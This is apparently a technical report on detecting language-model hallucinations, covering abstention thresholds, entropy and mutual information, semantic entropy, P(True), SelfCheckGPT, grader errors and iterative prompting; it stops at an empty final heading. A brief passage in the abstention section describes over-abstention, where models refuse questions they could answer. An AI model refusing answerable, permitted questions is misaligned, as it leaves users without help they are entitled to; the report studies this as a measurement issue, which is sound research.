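# Cross-model verification and information-theoretic uncertainty measures for detecting language model hallucinations

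## Hallucination, abstention and the measurement of uncertainty

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it will produce a fluent answer to almost any question. Some of these answers are false or unsupported, and researchers call them hallucinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or from a document the user supplied. This report deals mostly with factual questions, where a hallucination is a wrong answer.

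Language models' wrong answers tend to look plausible. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular systems what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong, and none declined to answer. The paper attributes such errors partly to the first stage of training, where a model can learn the patterns of spelling but has no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from this stage will hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals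 wrong, since these occur many times in the training text.

### When it pays to abstain

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Whether a system should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If L is 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if L is 3 and to 90% if L is 9.

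If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a guess can never lower the score. Most popular benchmarks score answers this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, but gpt-5-thinking-mini comes out ahead once the penalty for an error exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer.

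Models can also abstain too often, refusing questions they could have answered. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention, describes this as over-abstention. A system that refuses every question makes no errors but is useless. To decide when to abstain, a system needs a score that is high for answers likely to be wrong and low for the rest.

### Two questions with varied answers

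Such a score can be based on the probabilities a model uses to produce text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer with two tokens of probability 0.6 and 0.9 has probability 0.54. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, and software can sample from it by picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates hallucination detectors, follows the common practice of drawing ten samples at temperature 1 to measure how much the answers vary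 and one at 0.1 as the answer to grade.

A model's answers to the same question can vary whether they are right or wrong. Ten responses to "Name a European capital" might include Paris, Rome, Vienna and Madrid, all of them right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which few texts mention, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the true date is in autumn.

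The questions about capitals and the birthday both produce varied answers, but the model should abstain only on the birthday. The capitals question has many right answers, so the spread in its answers is aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge would not remove. The spread over birthdays is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and would vanish if the model had learned the date.

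The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is held fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone measures the coin's full physical state. Similarly, a user who clarifies an ambiguous question can remove a spread of answers that more facts about the world would not have reduced. In this section the question stays fixed, so a spread over several right answers counts as aleatoric.

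A model's answers also do not necessarily vary when it does not know the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. A wrong answer that a model repeats consistently is a confident error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) identifies familiar human misconceptions as another source of false answers that do not come from random guessing, and notes that any detector that relies on agreement can miss consistent errors.

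### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model answers "1947" half the time and "1974" the other half, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it answers "1947" nine times in ten and "1974" otherwise, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats. If it always gives the same answer, the entropy is zero, whether or not the answer is true.

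The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are identical. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence of p from q is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters.

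Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))].

Suppose X and Y are two answers, each of which is "1947" or "1974" with equal probability. If they are independent, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. If they match 80% of the time, the two matching combinations have probability 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, so the mutual information is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats. If they always match, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of either answer.

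Mutual information gives the aleatoric–epistemic distinction a mathematical form. In the Bayesian account that Kang and colleagues set out, the training data leave several settings of the model's weights plausible. The total entropy of the answer is the average entropy within each setting, which is the aleatoric part, plus the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the epistemic part. If one of two equally plausible settings always answers "3 July" and the other always answers "15 June", the total entropy is 0.693 nats, all of it epistemic. The total is the same when both settings answer "Paris" half the time and "Rome" half the time, but then all of it is aleatoric, so total entropy alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. In practice, the user of a language model has only one setting of the weights, so a detector needs a substitute for the others.

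### Grouping answers by meaning

These formulas need a list of distinct outcomes, but different strings can have the same meaning, as "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The city of Paris" do. If a fourth sample is "Lyon", counting strings gives an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Counting meanings gives two outcomes, with shares of three quarters and one quarter, and an entropy of 0.562 nats. Detectors therefore often group samples that mean the same thing into answer clusters.

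One way to cluster answers by meaning is to use an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each follows from the other. The test has to run both ways because "Paris" implies "a city in France", but not the reverse.

A judge model can also be prompted to decide whether two answers agree. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues showed a model a question and two of its own answers, and asked whether the answers were consistent. Word overlap takes less compute than either method but is cruder. "He was born in 1947" and "He was born in 1974" share four of their five words, while "Paris" and "the French capital" share none. Any mistake at this step affects the uncertainty score. Splitting one meaning across clusters inflates the entropy, and merging different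 answers hides a disagreement.

### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, mark its responses right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones received higher uncertainty scores. The table ranks ten hypothetical responses from least to most uncertain. Its last column gives the error rate if the system answers every question down to that row and abstains on the rest.

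| Rank | Answer | Share answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The most common summary of how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

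Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of questions answered. Accuracy at fixed coverage is a single point on this curve. At 50% coverage, for example, the system gets 80% of its answers right. The curve also gives the largest coverage that keeps accuracy at 80% or more, which here is 60%. Unlike the AUROC, it shows that half of the answers in the safest fifth are wrong, because of the confident error at rank 2.

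### Who marks the answers

All these figures depend on how the answers are graded, and people rarely do the grading. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% graded answers automatically. The most common method was a judge model, which typically sees the question, a reference answer and the answer being graded, and returns a verdict. Only 23% of the papers that used automatic grading checked it against human judgement.

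Random marking errors lower a detector's AUROC fairly mildly. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that flipping each mark with probability p turns an AUROC of A into A(1 − 2p) + p when right and wrong answers are about equally common. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the judge GPT-5 mini agreed with human marks on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, which gives a realistic p of 0.047. If errors at that rate were random, they would lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.82. Better detectors lose more, but the ranking of detectors stays the same.

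Judges' errors are systematic, however. Of GPT-5 mini's 87 disagreements with the human marks, 83 were correct answers that it marked wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, identify one cause of such errors using 900 answers with human marks. A judge may treat anything absent from the short reference answer as a hallucination, and so penalise a correct answer for adding a true detail. Asking the judge about factual correctness brought its marks closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model.

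In the ten-question example, a single error of this kind at rank 1 cuts the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.56. The opposite error, marking the false answer at rank 2 as correct, raises it from 0.75 to 0.95. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that marking errors distort the comparison of detectors whenever they correlate with the detectors' scores. Their main example is length. Longer answers have lower total probability, and some word-overlap measures also give them lower scores, so the detector and the marker agree because of length, regardless of whether the answer is true.

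The way answers are marked can greatly distort a detector's measured performance. In *The Illusion of Progress*, one detector based on token probabilities scored an AUROC of 0.852 when answers were marked by word overlap and 0.584 when a judge model marked the same answers. Ilia and Aziz found that poor marking penalizes the most informative detectors most. Under bad judges, the method that ranked first by human marks often ranked between fourth and sixth out of seven.

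Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, but it cannot remove errors that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues also warn that using one model both as judge and as part of the detector can inflate the detector's score. This matters for any method that checks one model with another. If the verifier and the judge share an error, both will accept the same false answer, and the evaluation will count the detector as correct.

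### Three sources of evidence

This reference compares three places to look for signs that an answer is wrong, each requiring different access to the model. Some commercial systems return only text, while others also return token probabilities.

The target model, whose answer is being checked, can supply evidence in two ways. In self-evaluation, a program asks the model to judge or rate its own answer. In self-consistency, the program samples several answers and measures how far they agree in meaning, for example by counting clusters of answers that mean the same thing. Both methods can work from text alone, but token probabilities allow finer versions. Self-evaluation can use the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked about its answer, and self-consistency can weight the clusters by probability when computing semantic entropy, the entropy over answer clusters.

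The dependence between a model's successive answers is a different signal of uncertainty. In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed putting an earlier answer into the prompt, asking the question again, and estimating the mutual information between the answers. Kang and colleagues class this estimator as needing only text, though the program must also control the prompt.

Other models can check the target model's answer by criticising it or by answering the same question themselves. This requires only the target's text, so it works on closed commercial systems. At least one verifier model has to be run, and if its weights are public, its token probabilities are available even when the target's are not.

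## The case for relying on the model's own answers

The simplest way to check an answer is to use the model that gave it. This requires no verifier model, no database and, in most versions, no labelled examples. The version that uses the least compute adds one short request to the original question.

Some evidence also suggests that a model has information about its own knowledge that other models lack. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Two models of similar ability, trained on different text, were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested whether token probabilities could reveal errors in passages written by GPT-3. The best of four probability-based scores correlated with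 human ratings of the passages at 0.58 when the probabilities came from GPT-3, but at only 0.36 when they came from LLaMA-30B. Part of that gap may reflect style rather than knowledge, since one model can assign a low probability to another's ordinary wording.

Self-evaluation uses the target model's own rating of an answer, while self-consistency uses only the answers the model gives when sampled repeatedly. The results can conflict, because a model may rate an answer as probably true and still give a different one the next time.

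### Asking for a judgement

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a self-evaluation score called P(True). A program gets an answer from the model, then writes a new prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The program reads the probability that the model assigns to "(A)", without waiting for a reply. If that probability is 0.8, P(True) is 0.8 and the uncertainty score is 0.2.

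The largest model in these experiments had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). On tasks including trivia, arithmetic and programming, its answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. The advantage grew with model size, which fits the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

P(True) was less reliable as a literal probability. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored 70% are right 70% of the time. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples with known verdicts mostly fixed the calibration but improved the AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on short answers. This variant combines the two approaches, since the model can check whether its other answers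 agree.

Models also had more trouble judging their own answers than those of smaller models, probably because the knowledge that made a model likely to give a false answer also makes that answer look true when the model reviews it.

When a system returns only text, a cruder form of self-evaluation is to ask the model to state its confidence, typically as a number from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities.

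### Observing repeated answers

The main self-consistency score is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. A program samples several answers to a question x, groups them into answer clusters c, and computes

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x).

P(c|x) is the total probability of the sampled answers in cluster c, rescaled so that the cluster probabilities sum to 1. If the system does not return token probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can replace it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) that this "discrete" version works about as well.

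Suppose a program asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats.

The score would be zero if all ten answers meant Canberra, and ln 10 = 2.303 nats if all ten had different meanings. It applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it is 0.898 whether the system replies "Canberra" or "Sydney", while P(True) can rate the two replies differently.

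Sampling uses most of the compute. Generating ten short answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, but clustering them adds little, because the entailment model is small and compares two answers faster than a large model writes a single token. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough.

Entropy computed from very few samples can miss answers that the model might have given. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, suggest measuring the probability of these unseen answers directly. If the samples contain only "vatican", with probability 0.48, and "vatican city", with 0.32, then 0.20 remains for everything else. On 500 trivia questions, this remainder predicted errors about as well as ordinary entropy over strings, and it worked even with one sample.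 The method requires token probabilities.

Longer texts need a different procedure because two biographies of the same person can agree on some facts and conflict on others, so SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, then sampled 20 alternative versions of each. For every sentence in the original, a model judged whether each alternative supported it. A "yes" counted as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score was the average. If 15 of the 20 alternatives don't support a sentence giving a birth date, its score is 0.75.

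Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The study measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector flags false sentences without flagging true ones. Random scores would get 73% here. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article gave 93.6%, so on this measure the model's own alternative answers were nearly as useful as a reference text. The reference text was clearly better for ranking whole passages by accuracy, with a correlation to human ratings of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT.

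These SelfCheckGPT results used a second model, ChatGPT, to compare the texts. When GPT-3 made the comparisons itself, using four alternatives per passage, the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT used the same four.

### How well the scores detect errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The advantage held across model families and sizes. However, P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and they suggested it might become more competitive on very capable models.

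A 2025 comparison by Kang and colleagues gives some support to that suggestion. The table shows AUROCs for two newer models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and claims in generated biographies (FactScore-Bio).

| Model and score | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3 8B, stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |
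| Llama-3 8B, semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o-mini, P(True) | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |

On Llama-3 8B, semantic entropy was the best of the three scores for trivia and mathematics. On GPT-4o-mini, a form of self-evaluation was best on every task, but the form varied. Stated confidence was the best score for trivia and the worst for mathematics. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little on about 1,000 questions. Still, nothing in the table suggests that semantic entropy is the best choice for every model.

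Other tests show how much the results depend on the model and the subject. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for semantic entropy on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the entropy of the answer token on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which spans 14 subject areas. This measure is close to semantic entropy when the answer is just the label of an option. The overall AUROC was 0.77 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.52, barely above chance, for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Qwen's AUROC ranged from 0.83 in biology to 0.67 in history, and it was slightly lower on questions that required reasoning.

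All these models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over.

### Thresholds, prompts and conversations

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but a working system also needs a threshold above which it abstains. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether thresholds for 19 scores still worked when the questions changed. They chose each threshold to catch a target share of wrong answers on one dataset, then measured the share it caught on TriviaQA. If the target is 80% and the threshold catches 70%, the error is 10 percentage points. They averaged this error over all targets from 0 to 100%.

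For Llama-3 8B, thresholds from other TriviaQA questions gave an average error of 3.5 points for both semantic entropy and P(True). When the thresholds came from mathematics problems, the error rose to 7.3 points for semantic entropy and 25.5 for P(True). For stated confidence, the error was 17.2 points with the TriviaQA thresholds and 28 with the mathematics ones. One plausible cause is that models tend to state a few round numbers, so a small change in the threshold affects many answers at once. Semantic entropy's thresholds also transferred better than those of either form of self-evaluation on GPT-4o-mini. The score with the highest AUROC may not give the intended abstention rate. Conformal abstention, which uses labelled questions to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, also depends on those questions resembling the ones users will ask.

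Bakman and colleagues also tested how changes to the prompt affect the scores. Adding one or two typing errors, or placing three earlier questions and answers before the current one, had little effect on most scores. Three exchanges are too few to show how the scores would perform in conversations of hundreds of messages. Telling the model to answer with confidence and avoid hesitation had a larger effect, making several scores worse at detecting errors, though those that compare the meanings of sampled answers were less affected than most.

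Sampling settings also affect self-consistency. If the temperature is too low, the answers hardly vary, and if it is too high, the model makes mistakes on facts it would otherwise get right. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details made little difference.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) includes an example of how far two uncertainty scores from the same model can diverge. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters chose a wrong option with a token entropy of zero, yet five samples produced four different options and a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats. Sampling at temperature 1 would almost always return the same token if that token had nearly all the probability. The two scores therefore presumably come from different settings, and a threshold for one would be useless for the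 other.

A model that replies "I don't know" every time has low entropy, just like one that repeats a correct fact. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy therefore becomes less informative as training teaches models to decline more often. A system can avoid this problem by identifying refusals before it computes entropy.

### Confident errors

The main objection to self-consistency is that it cannot detect confident errors. When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model gives the same correct answer every time. More samples do not help if they also repeat the mistake.

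In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several scores separated self-consistent errors from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Results below 0.5 are possible because correct answers sometimes vary a little while these errors hardly vary at all, which can give the errors lower entropy than the correct answers.

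P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors, but its AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 were all above chance. Asking the model to judge its own answer can therefore catch some mistakes that repeated sampling misses, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. Bakman and colleagues found that even a simple average of several scores can noticeably improve detection.

Semantic entropy also does poorly on TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily.

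Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can hallucinate with high certainty even on questions where other tests show that they have the correct knowledge. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain every case, and the finding weakens the assumption that a model with the correct knowledge will show uncertainty when it answers wrongly.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) makes a broader version of the objection. It applied several detectors, including a variant of SelfCheckGPT, to 16 models. The scores tracked whether an answer stayed the same across prompts more closely than whether it was correct. One would expect this of methods that observe behaviour, and they remain useful only to the extent that unstable answers are also wrong.

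### Whether confident errors are rare enough to tolerate

Farquhar and colleagues accept that semantic entropy does not address consistent errors. They target what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and argue that these make up a large part of the problem. As evidence, they cite a competing detector that was trained on labelled mistakes and could in principle spot errors of any kind, but had a lower average AUROC (0.687) than semantic entropy. This evidence is indirect, since the competing detector may have been weak.

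Li and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and found that the model produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share with zero semantic entropy may be higher, because some errors are worded differently across samples but mean the same thing.

If 12% of errors had zero entropy and semantic entropy were otherwise perfect, its AUROC could still reach 0.94, because it would rank the other 88% of errors correctly and do no better than chance on the 12%. The measured AUROC for this model and dataset was 0.705. Errors repeated in every sample therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall, and most of it must come from errors that vary only slightly and correct answers that vary too much.

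Whether 12% is tolerable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A model might answer 1,000 questions and get 400 wrong, 48 of them with complete consistency. Even if the system keeps all 600 correct answers and abstains on the other 352 errors, 48 of its 648 remaining answers are wrong, or 7.4%. If each right answer earns 1 point, the total score is positive as long as each wrong answer loses less than 12.5 points (600/48). This error rate may be acceptable for a trivia assistant, but a medical service that needs 99% accuracy could not reach that accuracy by adjusting the threshold.

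Training can reduce the number of confident errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to phrase the same answer in many ways, which made the meaning of their answers vary more, mainly when the answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same task raised it to 0.803, so training for varied phrasing accounts for only about a third of the gain. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which users of closed commercial systems do not have.

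Self-consistency may miss a larger share of errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made fewer errors overall, because errors that vary between samples became much less common. The number of self-consistent errors, which self-consistency cannot detect, stayed roughly level or rose slightly.

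## Mutual information between a model's successive answers

Self-consistency misses errors a model repeats and also raises false alarms. Ten correct answers to "Name a European capital" can have the same semantic entropy as ten wrong guesses at a birthday, so a system that abstains when entropy is high would decline a question the model can answer.

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij, György and Szepesvári (2024) proposed iterative prompting to tell these cases apart. A program asks the model a question, adds one of its answers to the prompt and asks the question again. If the model has learned the distribution of correct answers, the earlier answer should not change its next one. If it has not learned someone's birthday, it treats "3 July" in the prompt as evidence and becomes more likely to repeat it. The mutual information between successive answers measures how strongly the second depends on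 the first, and a high value is a reason to abstain.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that estimating epistemic uncertainty requires evidence beyond the model's first set of answers. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution of answers from the model's distribution. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If both are right and equally common, the divergence is zero. If only one is right, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that distribution, such as semantic entropy, can distinguish them. Iterative prompting adds the distributions that the model produces after seeing each answer.

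The score is related to the Bayesian mutual information between an answer and the model's weights, but is not the same. Suppose several settings of the weights are plausible, one unknown setting produces both answers, and the answers are independent once the setting is fixed. The first answer then gives information about the second only by giving information about the setting, so the mutual information between the answers cannot exceed the mutual information between one answer and the weights. In the earlier examples, both quantities are 0.693 nats when the two settings always give different birthdays, and zero when both settings choose evenly between Paris and Rome. Iterative prompting is meant to get the same information from a single model, and it works only if the model responds to a shown answer roughly as this mixture of settings would.

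### Calculating the score

The steps below follow Sharma and David (2025), who restated the method in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* and adapted it to computer programs.

First, the program samples several answers and records the probability of each. Suppose the question is when someone was born, and the model gives "1947" a probability of 0.30, "in 1947" 0.10 and "1974" 0.40.

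Next, the program puts one answer into the prompt, repeats the question and reads the probability that the model now assigns to each sampled answer. With "1947" in the prompt, the three probabilities might become 0.50, 0.22 and 0.08. With "1974" in the prompt, they might be 0.06, 0.02 and 0.72.

The program then merges answers that mean the same thing and adds up their probabilities. According to Sharma and David, the 2024 version used word overlap for this step, which is workable for answers of one or two words. In the example, each year has a total probability of 0.40 before the prompt contains an answer. When one of the years is added to the prompt, that year has 0.72 and the other has 0.08.

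Each pair of totals adds up to 0.80 because the samples do not cover everything the model might say. Dividing each total by 0.80 gives probabilities that add up to 1. Each year has a probability of 0.5 at first. When one of the years is in the prompt, its probability is 0.9 and the other year's is 0.1.

Write p(i) for the initial probability of cluster i, and p(t|i) for the probability of cluster t when the prompt contains an answer from cluster i. The program forms two distributions over pairs of answers:

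P(i,t) = p(i) p(t|i)

R(i,t) = p(i) Σⱼ p(j) p(t|j)

P is the model's joint distribution of the first and second answers. R is the product of P's marginals, the joint distribution the two answers would have if they were independent.

| First answer | Second answer | Joint P | Product R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1947 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1947 | 1974 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1974 | 1947 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1974 | 1974 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

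The mutual information is the divergence of P from R, which here is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats. If the answer in the prompt did not affect the model's next answer, all four joint probabilities would be 0.25 and the mutual information would be zero. Semantic entropy would be 0.693 nats in both cases.

R uses the average distribution of the second answer, which can differ from the distribution of the first. The score therefore doesn't increase if the prompt shifts the model's answers in the same way whichever previous answer it contains. For example, if the model always answered 1947 after seeing any previous answer, the second answer would not depend on the first, and the mutual information would be zero.

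The full estimator includes two small constants, γ₁ and γ₂:

Î = Σ P(i,t) ln [(P(i,t) + γ₁)/(R(i,t) + γ₂)]

These constants prevent division by zero and reduce the influence of rare pairs, which is useful because the model's probabilities for very unlikely answers may be unreliable. If both constants are 0.01, the score in the example only falls from 0.368 to 0.367. But for a pair with a joint probability of 0.001 and a product of 0.00001, the ratio falls from 100 to about 1.1.

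If the program samples ten answers, it then computes up to 100 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of an answer in the prompt and an answer to score. Scoring a text takes less time than generating one because the model can process all the text's tokens at once. The program can reduce the number of combinations by choosing only one answer from each cluster to place in a prompt.

### A lower bound on the model's error

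The theoretical argument for the score starts from the true distribution of answers, Q. If two people who know the subject answer independently, their pair of answers has the distribution Q × Q. The error of the model's joint distribution P is its divergence from this ideal:

D(P‖Q×Q) = Σ P(x,y) ln [P(x,y)/(Q(x)Q(y))]

Let P₁ and P₂ be the marginals of P, which are the model's distributions for the first and second answers. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by P₁(x)P₂(y) splits the ratio into three factors:

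P(x,y)/(Q(x)Q(y)) = [P(x,y)/(P₁(x)P₂(y))] × [P₁(x)/Q(x)] × [P₂(y)/Q(y)]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Averaging each term over P gives

D(P‖Q×Q) = I(P) + D(P₁‖Q) + D(P₂‖Q)

where I(P) is the mutual information between the two answers. A divergence is never negative, so the error is at least I(P). The program can calculate this bound without knowing Q, which makes it attractive for questions with no reference answer.

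The score is a lower bound on the error, so a high score implies a large error, but a low score is compatible with an error of any size. Suppose one of two answers has a probability of 0.99 in both marginals. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either marginal, so the score is at most −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats. This limit holds even if the favoured answer is wrong. If the true distribution had the two probabilities reversed, each marginal would diverge from it by 4.50 nats, and the total error would be about 9 nats.

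In practice, the score for such a question would usually be exactly zero. If one meaning has a probability of 0.99, ten samples will all share it about 90% of the time, and the mutual information of a single cluster is zero. Iterative prompting therefore misses confident errors, as semantic entropy does.

The error in this formula also differs somewhat from the error that matters to a user, because it includes the effect of copying an earlier answer. Suppose that 1947 and 1974 in the example were both acceptable answers and equally common. The model's initial distribution would then be perfect, as would the average distribution of its second answer. Its error would still be 0.368 nats, all of it from repeating the answer in the prompt. The bound would remain correct, since independent experts would not copy each other, but the model would have no gap in its knowledge of the answers. A positive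 score therefore shows that the model predicts pairs of answers badly. Concluding that it lacks knowledge also requires assuming that it copies only when it lacks knowledge.

### Training a model on pairs of answers

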